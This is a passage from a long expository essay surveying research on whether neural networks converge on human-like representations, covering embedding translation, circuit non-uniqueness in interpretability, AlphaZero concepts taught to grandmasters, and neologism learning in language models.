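Later work found similar effects of other human limits. In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues reported that codes could extend to new combinations of properties without separate symbols for each property. But codes with separate symbols were easier for new networks to learn. This may be one reason human languages are built that way, since every child has to learn them. In 2021, they had networks communicate about colours. With a limited set of separate symbols, the networks divided the colours about as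 efficiently as human languages do, trading accuracy against simplicity in much the same way. When they used continuous signals, the networks developed more complicated and less efficient systems.

These are tiny artificial worlds, and a code for sending messages isn't the same as an internal representation. In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni examined the internal representations of networks playing a game in which they communicated about photographs. The two players' representations came to match each other almost perfectly but didn't capture what kind of object was in the picture. The players could even succeed with images of random noise. Two systems can therefore develop closely matching representations that don't correspond to anything people would recognise.

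A shared task wasn't enough to make these codes human-like. Giving the networks limits that people also have, on memory, effort or the number of words, helped. This supports the hopeful argument only if future machines have those limits too.

### Comparing networks with people

If networks converge on the human record, they should at least resemble humans. A common test shows people and networks three pictures and asks for the odd one out, so a guess is right a third of the time. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new human judgements of this kind for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Many of the networks did about as well as people on sets that tested the boundary between two classes of object. On sets of three very different things, the networks chose the same picture as most people only 36% to 57% of the time, while people agreed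 with one another 62% of the time.

The networks lacked the broad categories. One placed lizards far from other animals and near some plants and fruits, because their colours, textures or backgrounds were similar. It had learned from photographs that people took and labelled, but hadn't acquired anything like the human concept "animal". So the human-record explanation can't be that networks simply absorb the concepts of the people who made their data.

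Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted one model to match a small set of human judgements, used it to generate a much larger set, and trained other models on that set. Afterwards, the models matched the choice most people made 66% to 69% of the time on the broad categories. They also became more like each other. They improved in 32 of 40 cases at recognising new classes from a single example, and made fewer mistakes on photographs chosen to be difficult for machines.

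A defender of natural concepts can take this as evidence that human categories follow real divisions in the world, since adopting them helped. Lizards do have more in common with fish than with fruit. But people also named the classes in the tests, so a network with more human-like categories has an advantage in matching their labels. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show that human categories also help with a task in which people didn't define the right answers.

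An experiment with brain recordings came unusually close to separating the two explanations. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained the same vision model from scratch separately on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million satellite images and 10 million microscope images of cells. They then tested how well each version's activations predicted the brain activity of people looking at everyday photographs.

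All three versions became more brain-like as they trained. Pictures of cells contain no dogs or chairs, so something the model learned from them must also be useful for ordinary vision. The researchers think this is mostly low-level visual structure, which the brain processes early. But the version trained on everyday photographs became clearly more brain-like than the other two in nearly all the brain regions they examined. It had an advantage, since the test also used everyday photographs.

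Size mattered much less. In a separate comparison of models trained on everyday photographs, a roughly fifty-fold increase in size raised the average correlation with brain activity only from 0.096 to 0.107. If these models were converging on a single representation that brains also have, most were doing so very slowly.

The evidence on language is similar. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Several found that larger models predicted brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained models of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A larger model provides more numbers to fit to the scans, whether or not it has learned anything. Another study found that a model needed only about 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child,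 to get close to the highest similarity. Getting better at predicting text after that made no difference. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis overall. That seems generous, because people wrote the text the models learned from, so we would expect some resemblance to human brains whether models converge on the world or on the human record of it.

### Patterns that people don't see

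Even a network that learns only from human photographs can pick up real regularities that no human has noticed. A change too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these mistakes, which many researchers had regarded as a kind of glitch, happen because the networks respond to genuine patterns in the data.

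Suppose that a classifier sorts pictures into two classes, with labels *y* of +1 and −1. Ilyas and colleagues treated a feature *f* as any number computed from a picture *x*. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0.$$

It is useful but *non-robust* if a tiny change δ, chosen to do as much harm as possible, makes it misleading on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

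To test whether such features exist, they altered pictures very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. In one version, they altered every picture of a cat so that the network classified it as a deer, and labelled it "deer". To a person, this dataset consists of cats labelled as deer, deer labelled as dogs, and so on. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

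Someone who learned only from what they could see would get every answer wrong. The new network got about 44% right, where guessing would give 10%. When the wrong labels were random instead of following a fixed rule, it got about 63% right. It must have learned from patterns that people couldn't see, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of deer. Networks of different designs converge on many of these patterns, which helps explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another.

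Later work weakened the claim. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that altered pictures can fool a network without containing any useful pattern, so some of these errors are simply mistakes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks that learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts for one kind of training instead of features that any capable system would use. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues found that networks of different designs became more alike when they were trained to resist tiny changes. Making networks a little more like people in this way seems to make them more like each other too.

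So a pattern can be real and useful for prediction without being one of our concepts. For most of these patterns, nobody has settled whether they are features of deer or just of photographs of deer.

### What would separate the two explanations

The human-record explanation currently fits more of the details. Networks differ according to their data, as the models of materials did, and everyday photographs make a vision model more brain-like than satellite images do. But the galaxy results are hard to explain this way. Data alone also can't explain why models trained on human photographs lack human categories, so their design and training must matter too. The world explanation is strongest where two views contain nearly the same information or depend on the same physics. It has much less support for the fine distinctions between everyday things. A separate objection to it is that different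 scales may call for different concepts.

A decisive experiment would compare a network trained on everyday photographs with one never exposed to human pictures, text or labels. The second could learn from sonar or radar on a robot that explores the same streets and homes. Researchers would have to use different designs for the two networks, correct for chance similarity, and check that both predicted their surroundings well. They would then make both networks more capable and see whether the similarity kept rising. If the sonar network came to separate dogs from cats in much the same way as the photograph network, the human record would be very unlikely to be the reason. If the two agreed only about walls and moving objects, however capable they became, the world explanation would be doubtful.

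It would also help to train several networks without the human record, each with different senses and goals. They might closely resemble one another but not the photograph network. The Platonic hypothesis would then be wrong about today's networks, whose similarity would come from us, but capable machines could still tend to reach a single way of representing the world that differs from ours. AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, is an early system of roughly this kind, but people invented the game. The agents that Silver and Sutton expect, which learn mostly from their own experience, would be a better test if they don't start as language models.

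## Does shared structure fix what a network's states mean?

All the similarity scores above depend on a list of matched pairs, such as pictures and their captions. Someone interpreting an unfamiliar mind has no such list. If structure alone can identify its states, a researcher should be able to discard the list and recover it by comparing the two arrangements.

### Translating without any pairs

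In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding models, which turn a passage of text into one vector so that search engines can find passages with similar meanings. They took two models at a time and gave each a million short passages that the other never received. They then trained a translator, vec2vec, to turn one model's vectors into the other's without using any information about which passage a vector came from.

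The translator converts a vector from either model into a shared space, and then converts the result into the other model's space. Its training puts four pressures on these converters:

1. Translated vectors should look like the target model's own. A separate network learns to tell real vectors from translated ones, and the training adjusts the translator to make this harder. A similar contest in the shared space makes it hard to tell which model a vector came from.
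2. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out the same.
3. So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
4. Passages should be as close together or far apart after translation as they were before.

A translator could satisfy the first pressure while mapping passages about dogs to where passages about tax law belong, as long as the vectors as a whole had the right shape. The other pressures make this much harder. When Jha and colleagues removed the round trip to the other model, the rule about distances, or the contest in the shared space, one translator's accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

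Vec2vec was tested on the vectors of 8,192 passages. A translation counted as correct if the nearest of the target model's vectors belonged to the same passage. Among five text models, 82% to 100% of translations were correct, compared with about one in 8,000 by guessing. Three of the models shared a design, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so the results among those three are less impressive than they look. But untranslated vectors from models of different designs almost never matched, and vec2vec still translated at least 82% of those correctly.

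The method is fragile. Of 15 attempts to train a translator between two unrelated models, only three reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results. One translator was 81% accurate after training on 50,000 of the source model's vectors, but 1% accurate after training on 10,000. On medical records, which are very different from the training passages, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. With CLIP, which was trained partly on images, it ranged from zero to 72%.

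This is still the best evidence that the arrangement of a network's states can be distinctive enough to identify each one. However, both spaces came from human text, and the researchers limit their claim to networks trained with the same goal on the same kind of data. Such networks could match because of the world they share or because of what people have written about it.

The translator also gets its link to English from the second model. A person can interpret a translated vector by putting sentences into that model and seeing which ones produce nearby vectors. Jha and colleagues used this to recover information from vectors alone, and for some pairs of models an AI judge found that the recovered text revealed information from 80% of the emails. A machine that had learned without human data might have no such model to pair with.

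### When a shape fits in only one way

Whether we can match two structures without known pairs depends on their shape. Suppose a network represents the four compass directions as the corners of a square, and we want to match them to the labeled corners of another square. Of the 24 ways to pair the corners, eight preserve every distance, because we can turn the square to any of four positions and flip it over in each. We can tell which directions are opposites, but not which one is north. More precise measurements won't help, since all eight matchings fit perfectly.

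If the four points form an irregular shape, with every pair a different distance apart, only one matching fits. Adding a fifth point to the square can have the same effect. If the network also has a state for "Arctic" that lies near north and slightly to the east, only one matching of the five points preserves all the distances.

Exact symmetry is probably rare in spaces with thousands of points, but near-symmetry can also cause mismatches, because two networks' distances never agree exactly. If cats and dogs have about the same distances to everything else, a small error can swap them when one network's states are matched to the other's.

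Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with pictures and words. They averaged a vision model's vectors for all the pictures in a class, and a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the class. They then looked for the matching π that made the distances between classes agree best, by minimising

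$$\sum_{i,j}\left(d^{\,\text{pictures}}_{ij}-d^{\,\text{words}}_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)}\right)^2.$$

Ten classes have about 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all. The most successful vision model, DINOv2, matched 80% of the classes correctly in one collection when paired with one language model, and all ten in a similar collection when paired with another. Most vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The researchers also sorted unlabelled pictures into ten clusters and matched the clusters to ten words, which gave 51% of the pictures the right label without showing the system any labelled pictures.

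These results are impressive, but ten everyday classes are a very small vocabulary. For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues searched for classes whose distances agreed especially well in the two models, which required already knowing the correct matching. Accuracy was high for some sets of fewer than 40 classes and fell as the sets grew. Larger sets also take far more computation to match, and for 100 classes their method could no longer guarantee that it had found the best matching.

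Some of the shared structure may also be shallower than it seems. When the researchers shuffled correct pairs of pictures and captions, the measured similarity fell, as they expected. It also fell, from a lower starting point, when they used raw pixels instead of a trained vision model. They suggest that pictures of similar things often have similar colours, such as the green of the fields behind farm animals. The structure found in pictures can therefore match the structure found in language partly because of similar colours.

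### What a translator needs

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out when translation should succeed without paired examples. Several of them belong to Project CETI, which aims to understand sperm whale communication. They illustrate one of their models of language with Welsh sentences about which animals eat which.

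| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | bwytaodd siarc siarc |
| salmon eat herring | bwytaodd eog bennog |
| sharks eat sharks | bwytaodd siarc eog |
| herring eat mysidacea (tiny crustaceans) | |

The word "bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" means "shark". The siarc also eats the eog, which must be the salmon, and the eog eats the bennog, which must be the herring.

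Without the sentences about sharks eating sharks, the Welsh sentences describe a chain of three animals and the English ones a chain of four. The Welsh chain then fits in two places, since "siarc, eog, bennog" could be "shark, salmon, herring" or "salmon, herring, mysidacea". The sentences about cannibal sharks had left only one possible match, as the extra point beside the square did.

In the general version, the unknown language has *r* concepts and the known one has *n*, with an average of *d* links per concept. The common ground α runs from 0, when the links in the two languages are unrelated, to 1, when they agree completely. After *m* sentences, the share of sentences that the best-fitting translator gets wrong is very likely to be at most a constant times

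$$\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m\,\alpha^{2}}}.$$

Only the second part shrinks as the translator hears more sentences. The first part comes from ambiguities like the one in the food chain, which more sentences about the same few facts can't resolve. A richer language has fewer of these ambiguities. If the common ground halves, each concept needs four times as many links to keep the first part the same size.

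This is encouraging for anyone interpreting a large network, because complexity makes its states easier to identify. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a model that assumes no structure in the unknown language. The translator then relies on what speakers of neither language would say, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Here a shared world directly helps an outsider identify meanings, because the laws of nature rule out the same nonsense for everyone, so a translation that produces a lot of it is probably wrong.

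But the theory requires that a correct translation exists and that the translator is simple compared with the language. In the food-chain model, for example, the translator has to translate each animal the same way every time. The main results also assume that no two expressions have the same translation. An interpreter who uses this theory therefore assumes that the machine has concepts which correspond to ours, which is the second step of the hopeful argument. The experiments on convergence left unclear how much common ground there is for fine distinctions. The bounds also show only that enough information is available, and finding the translator could still take too much computation.

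A faulty translator might go unnoticed. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through one and both find the conversation natural.

### What has the structure?

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that physics tells us only about the structure of the world outside our minds. We know that certain things stand in certain relations, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied the next year that such knowledge would be nearly empty, because any collection with the right number of members has any structure you like if you can choose the relation.

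We can give four spoons in a drawer the structure of the four compass directions by listing which pairs count as "neighbours", so that each spoon has two. So if we know only that some relation among four things has this structure, we know little more than that there are four of them. Russell conceded this point in a letter to Newman.

Blind matching mostly avoids the objection because the researchers don't choose the relation to suit the answer. They measure the same kind of distance in both models, and most arrangements of ten classes wouldn't match. A successful match is therefore evidence of which state in one model corresponds to which in the other, but it doesn't establish what either state is about.

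Several philosophical responses to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis question whether shared structure fixes meaning. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence but argues that the mathematics behind the hypothesis is purely relational. It compares patterns of similarity, and in theory networks converge on a statistic about which things occur together in the data. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, the paper treats the common pattern as a snapshot of how people use words and pictures, which changes over time.

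In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) also accept that separately trained systems share a structure. They point out that retraining a model preserves only the relations between its vectors, so a vector on its own carries no information about meaning. They reject the conclusion that the shared structure reveals a fundamental level of reality, and suggest that this structure might come from how people build embeddings, from human brains, or from conditions on Earth.

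These papers are right that relations between a network's states don't reveal what the states represent. But this is a limited objection, because a researcher who has the network can show it a dog and see which state becomes active. One such link can rule out interpretations that structure alone can't. For example, the corners of a square can be matched to the four compass points in eight ways that preserve their arrangement, but only two remain once we know which corner is north.

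A link between a state and dogs is also ambiguous. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state becomes active for dogs and occasionally for a horse in poor light. The intuitive reading is that the state means "dog" and the horse causes an error, but the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", which would make its response to the horse correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Comparing the network with another one won't solve it, because if both confuse the same horses with dogs, their structures will match perfectly on either reading.

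The paper's remedy is to look at what a state is for and how the rest of the system uses it. Some philosophers tie this function to evolution, which would exclude AI, but Nicholas Shea allows it to come from learning as well. If training corrected the network whenever it treated a horse as a dog, then its responses to horses count as errors, and "dog" is the better reading. This seems sensible, and it makes a state's meaning depend partly on what the network does with it, which the interpreter has to find out. It therefore matters whether the evidence supports only one account of the mechanism.

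### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and makes no mistakes.

There are several ways to compute XOR. You could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or you could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues count 56 such formulas within the depth they allow. They asked whether the standard tests of an explanation would identify the one the network uses.

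One common strategy is to look for a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers tested every part of the network that connected the inputs to the output and found 85 that computed XOR by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 complete readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

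In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network using an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm first checks whether at least one input is 1. Researchers run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, then copy the activations that seem to hold the result of this check into a run on 0 and 0. In the algorithm, this swap would combine "at least one" from the first run with "not both" from the second, so the output should change from 0 to 1. If every such swap has the predicted effect, the explanation passes the test.

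This is a much stricter test than a correlation, and interpretability researchers usually ask for this kind of evidence. Even so, when Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network, both passed perfectly, fitting the network in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, at least up to four, which fits the idea that extra tasks leave a network with fewer options. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

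*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of a network that more than one explanation fits. The network copies its input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If you delete either neuron and keep the other, the output is still always right. So A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass as explanations of how the network works.

The XOR network has only four possible inputs before noise, so there are few inputs on which rival explanations could predict different outputs. A language model has far more inputs, but it also has far more parts that can be combined into rival explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in such a model. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones add up to nearly the same result,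 and the small difference doesn't change the model's answer if that answer scores well above the others.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. The circuits found also depend on how researchers analyse the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis decisions and got different circuits that could not replace one another, which is more worrying than getting several descriptions of one mechanism.

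### A map that fits anything

In the XOR experiments, each step of an algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. But networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new variables. They can then swap the values of these variables between runs and convert the result back into activations.

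Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be as complicated as you like, *any* algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on *any* network that does the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that every output remains reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

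The map can do this because it can contain the algorithm itself. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The test then shows what the map can do, while the network does little more than store the input.

This is very close to Newman's objection. His spoons had the structure of a compass because we could choose any relation among them, and here we can choose any map. Putnam's shuffled dictionary depends on the same kind of freedom to choose.

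Sutter and colleagues also showed that the problem arises in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks a name accordingly. With a complicated map, the algorithm passed every interchange test even on models with random connection strengths, which had learned nothing and so had no method to discover.

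In a separate task, the researchers tested three algorithms on a small network that compared short lists of numbers for equality. Complicated maps made two of the algorithms fit almost perfectly at every layer. The third stayed at around 50%, apparently because even these maps weren't powerful enough. So even given the theorem, an explanation can fail the tests that researchers actually run, but passing them is weak evidence unless we know how much the map contributed to the fit.

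### Which explanations to keep

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a space but can't bend it. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed how well the model could do the task, as we would want from a test of what a network has learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) frames the choice of maps as a question about which operations on a network should count as evidence that it carries out an algorithm. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known at the time to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks do store some information that way.

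Still, the restriction is an assumption about how networks encode information, and it can be too strict or too loose. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that simple rotations missed meaningful features in harder tasks, while somewhat freer linear maps could find false ones. For example, one false feature, for the gender of a sentence's subject, seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't depend on gender.

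We could instead prefer the simplest explanation. This helps with Sutter and colleagues' result, because simpler maps succeeded more and more as their models trained. An explanation that needs a much simpler map on the trained network than on a random one probably reflects something the network learned. But often several explanations are equally simple. In the network with two copies of its input, A alone and B alone are equally simple, and both are wrong about how it works. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller circuits didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron justifies dismissing a completely different explanation.

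A better test is whether an explanation predicts new cases. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since they rely on perfect information about the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. New examples of the same kind aren't a demanding enough test, because the complicated maps got their perfect scores on examples held back from training. A researcher could try sentences with unfamiliar names, or with three people instead of two, where a map that had learned only the original pattern would be more likely to fail.

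New interventions can also separate explanations that agree on every input. In the network with two copies, if neuron A alone determined the output, switching A off would make the output always 0. Instead, the output doesn't change, because B still has a copy of the input. Switching off B likewise rules out the explanation that uses only B, which leaves the one that uses both neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding these interventions makes the explanation unique in this example.

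Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Rival explanations of a network could be just as harmless if they agreed about everything people wanted to predict or change. The explanations of the two-neuron network don't all meet this standard. Any of them can be used to predict the network's output, but stopping it from producing a 1 requires knowing about both neurons.

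## Can people learn concepts that machines have and they lack?

People might be unable to follow an explanation of a network even if it were correct and had passed every test researchers could think of. The concepts it uses could be real, common to many machines and correctly identified, but too strange or complicated for people to understand.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if it matters to what a machine does but people can't understand it, however well someone explains it. A concept that people merely lack doesn't count, because they might learn it. A machine could use a few alien concepts alongside thousands of familiar ones, so its whole way of thinking doesn't have to be alien, as it would be under the conceptual schemes that Davidson rejected.

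The principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong version, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided the intelligence belongs to some suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak version differs only in that people can understand most of what matters. In both versions, people may take as long as they need and use notes, good explanations and other aids.

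Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, the search for step-by-step causal explanations of networks, depends on at least the weak version. If most of the important concepts in a network were alien, researchers could locate every one of them and still be unable to explain the network to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi advise researchers to consider changing direction if someone refutes the weak version. But the field's need for the weak version doesn't make it true, and they say that they offer no argument for it.

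An analogy from the physicist David Deutsch suggests that people could learn such concepts. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above some threshold, in the same "complexity class", can likewise understand anything that other such minds understand. But running a program isn't the same as understanding it. If you worked through a trillion-parameter language model with pencil and paper, doing one multiplication per parameter at one per second, a single word would take about 32,000 years, and you would know the word but not why the model produced it. Nobody has defined the "complexity class" either. If it just means the minds that humans can understand, the principle is true by definition.

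This leaves us with experiments. The obvious one is to try to teach people the concepts learned by a machine that outperforms them at some task.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network of AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself without seeing any human games. This is decent evidence for the second step of the hopeful argument, at least within a game that people invented. But AlphaZero also plays better than any human, so it may have concepts that people lack.

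Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late, which are less likely to be simple.

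For each position, they recorded the network's activations along the continuation AlphaZero chose and along some inferior ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in which the chosen continuation always scored at least as high:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t,$$

where *z*⁺ stands for the activations on the chosen line and *z*⁻ for those on an inferior one. The thought is that AlphaZero chose the line because it contained more of something, such as active pieces. (For things AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Many directions can satisfy this condition, so the researchers preferred ones that used few neurons.

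Suppose a layer had only three neurons, rather than the 16,384 in one of the layers the researchers used. Over two steps, the chosen line gives activations of (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 2), and an inferior line gives (4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 4). Only the second neuron is higher on the chosen line at both steps, so the simplest direction uses that neuron alone.

This procedure produces many candidates, including many that are familiar or useful in only one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers collected positions that fitted each candidate and used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. To ensure that the student didn't already know the concept, they chose a version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the positions. The student trained on some of the positions and was tested on the rest. Students that trained on a concept's own positions improved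 much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human positions in 7,857. A concept passed if the main directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than an equal number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

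The novelty test is indirect because it compares games rather than what the players know. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely reach a position where it works.

Four grandmasters, who had each won some kind of world championship, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They next studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

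| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Everyone improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two.

### What a solved puzzle shows

Schut and colleagues report that the average gain per concept is statistically significant, but they call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Leaving out the three ties, performance improved on eight of ten concepts, and a fair coin gives at least eight heads in ten tosses about 5% of the time. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although it had one for the student networks, so the grandmasters might have learned only that these puzzles tend to have odd-looking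 answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for odd moves anyway.

One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks pointless. In one continuation, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which most players learn never to do. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn advance. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four new ones.

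But a player can find the correct move without having the concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. In the last round, on a puzzle for the same concept, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn's worth of material. AlphaZero's calculations treated the rook as badly placed there. Conversely, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which the researchers counted as wrong.

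Someone who understands a concept also knows when it doesn't apply. The puzzles couldn't test this, because the researchers had picked every position as a good example of some concept. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is part of what a usable explanation should allow, but nobody in the study could say exactly what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, though they say it isn't clear what its examples have in common.

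The study also provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since the researchers discarded nearly all the candidates before any human saw them, partly because they were hard to teach to a network. It does provide reasonable evidence that the best human experts can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts.

### Words for what the machine means

The grandmasters had to learn from examples because nobody had words for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need to invent such words. Chess players can discuss a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, without listing the squares each time. A successful word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also hope that new words will discourage people from reading human concepts into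 machines. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded them that the network's version of sentiment probably differed from theirs.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim more or less accept the obvious objection that we can describe any machine concept in the words we already have, but reply that the descriptions would be too long to use in conversation or to combine with other ideas. They make a good case that new words would be convenient, but they claim something stronger in their title. They also concede that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean we understand it.

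Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The researchers adjust only the new word's vector until prompts containing the word produce the right kind of answer. In one experiment, the model's own ratings determined what counted as right. Gemma, a small Google model, wrote several answers to each question and rated them, and the researchers trained the new word to capture whatever distinguished the highest-rated answers from the lowest-rated. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the answers Gemma rated lowest.

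Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues followed up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) by training new words for seven behaviours, including flattery and giving wrong answers. On average, a new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant, and tested its descriptions by using them in prompts in place of the words. Long descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved Gemma 83% of the way on average. The best single-word synonyms moved it 39% of the way.

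Gemma suggested a surprising synonym, "lack", for a word that meant "in a single sentence". People wouldn't guess what a "lack answer" is, but when the researchers asked Gemma for one, its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It is a small but clear case of two machines sharing an association that people don't have but can learn as soon as someone tells them.

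Replacing a word with its description shows whether the description produces the behaviour, but not whether it is accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127%, meaning that it made Gemma's answers even worse than the training examples. You could use this description to get bad answers without knowing what the word meant to the model.

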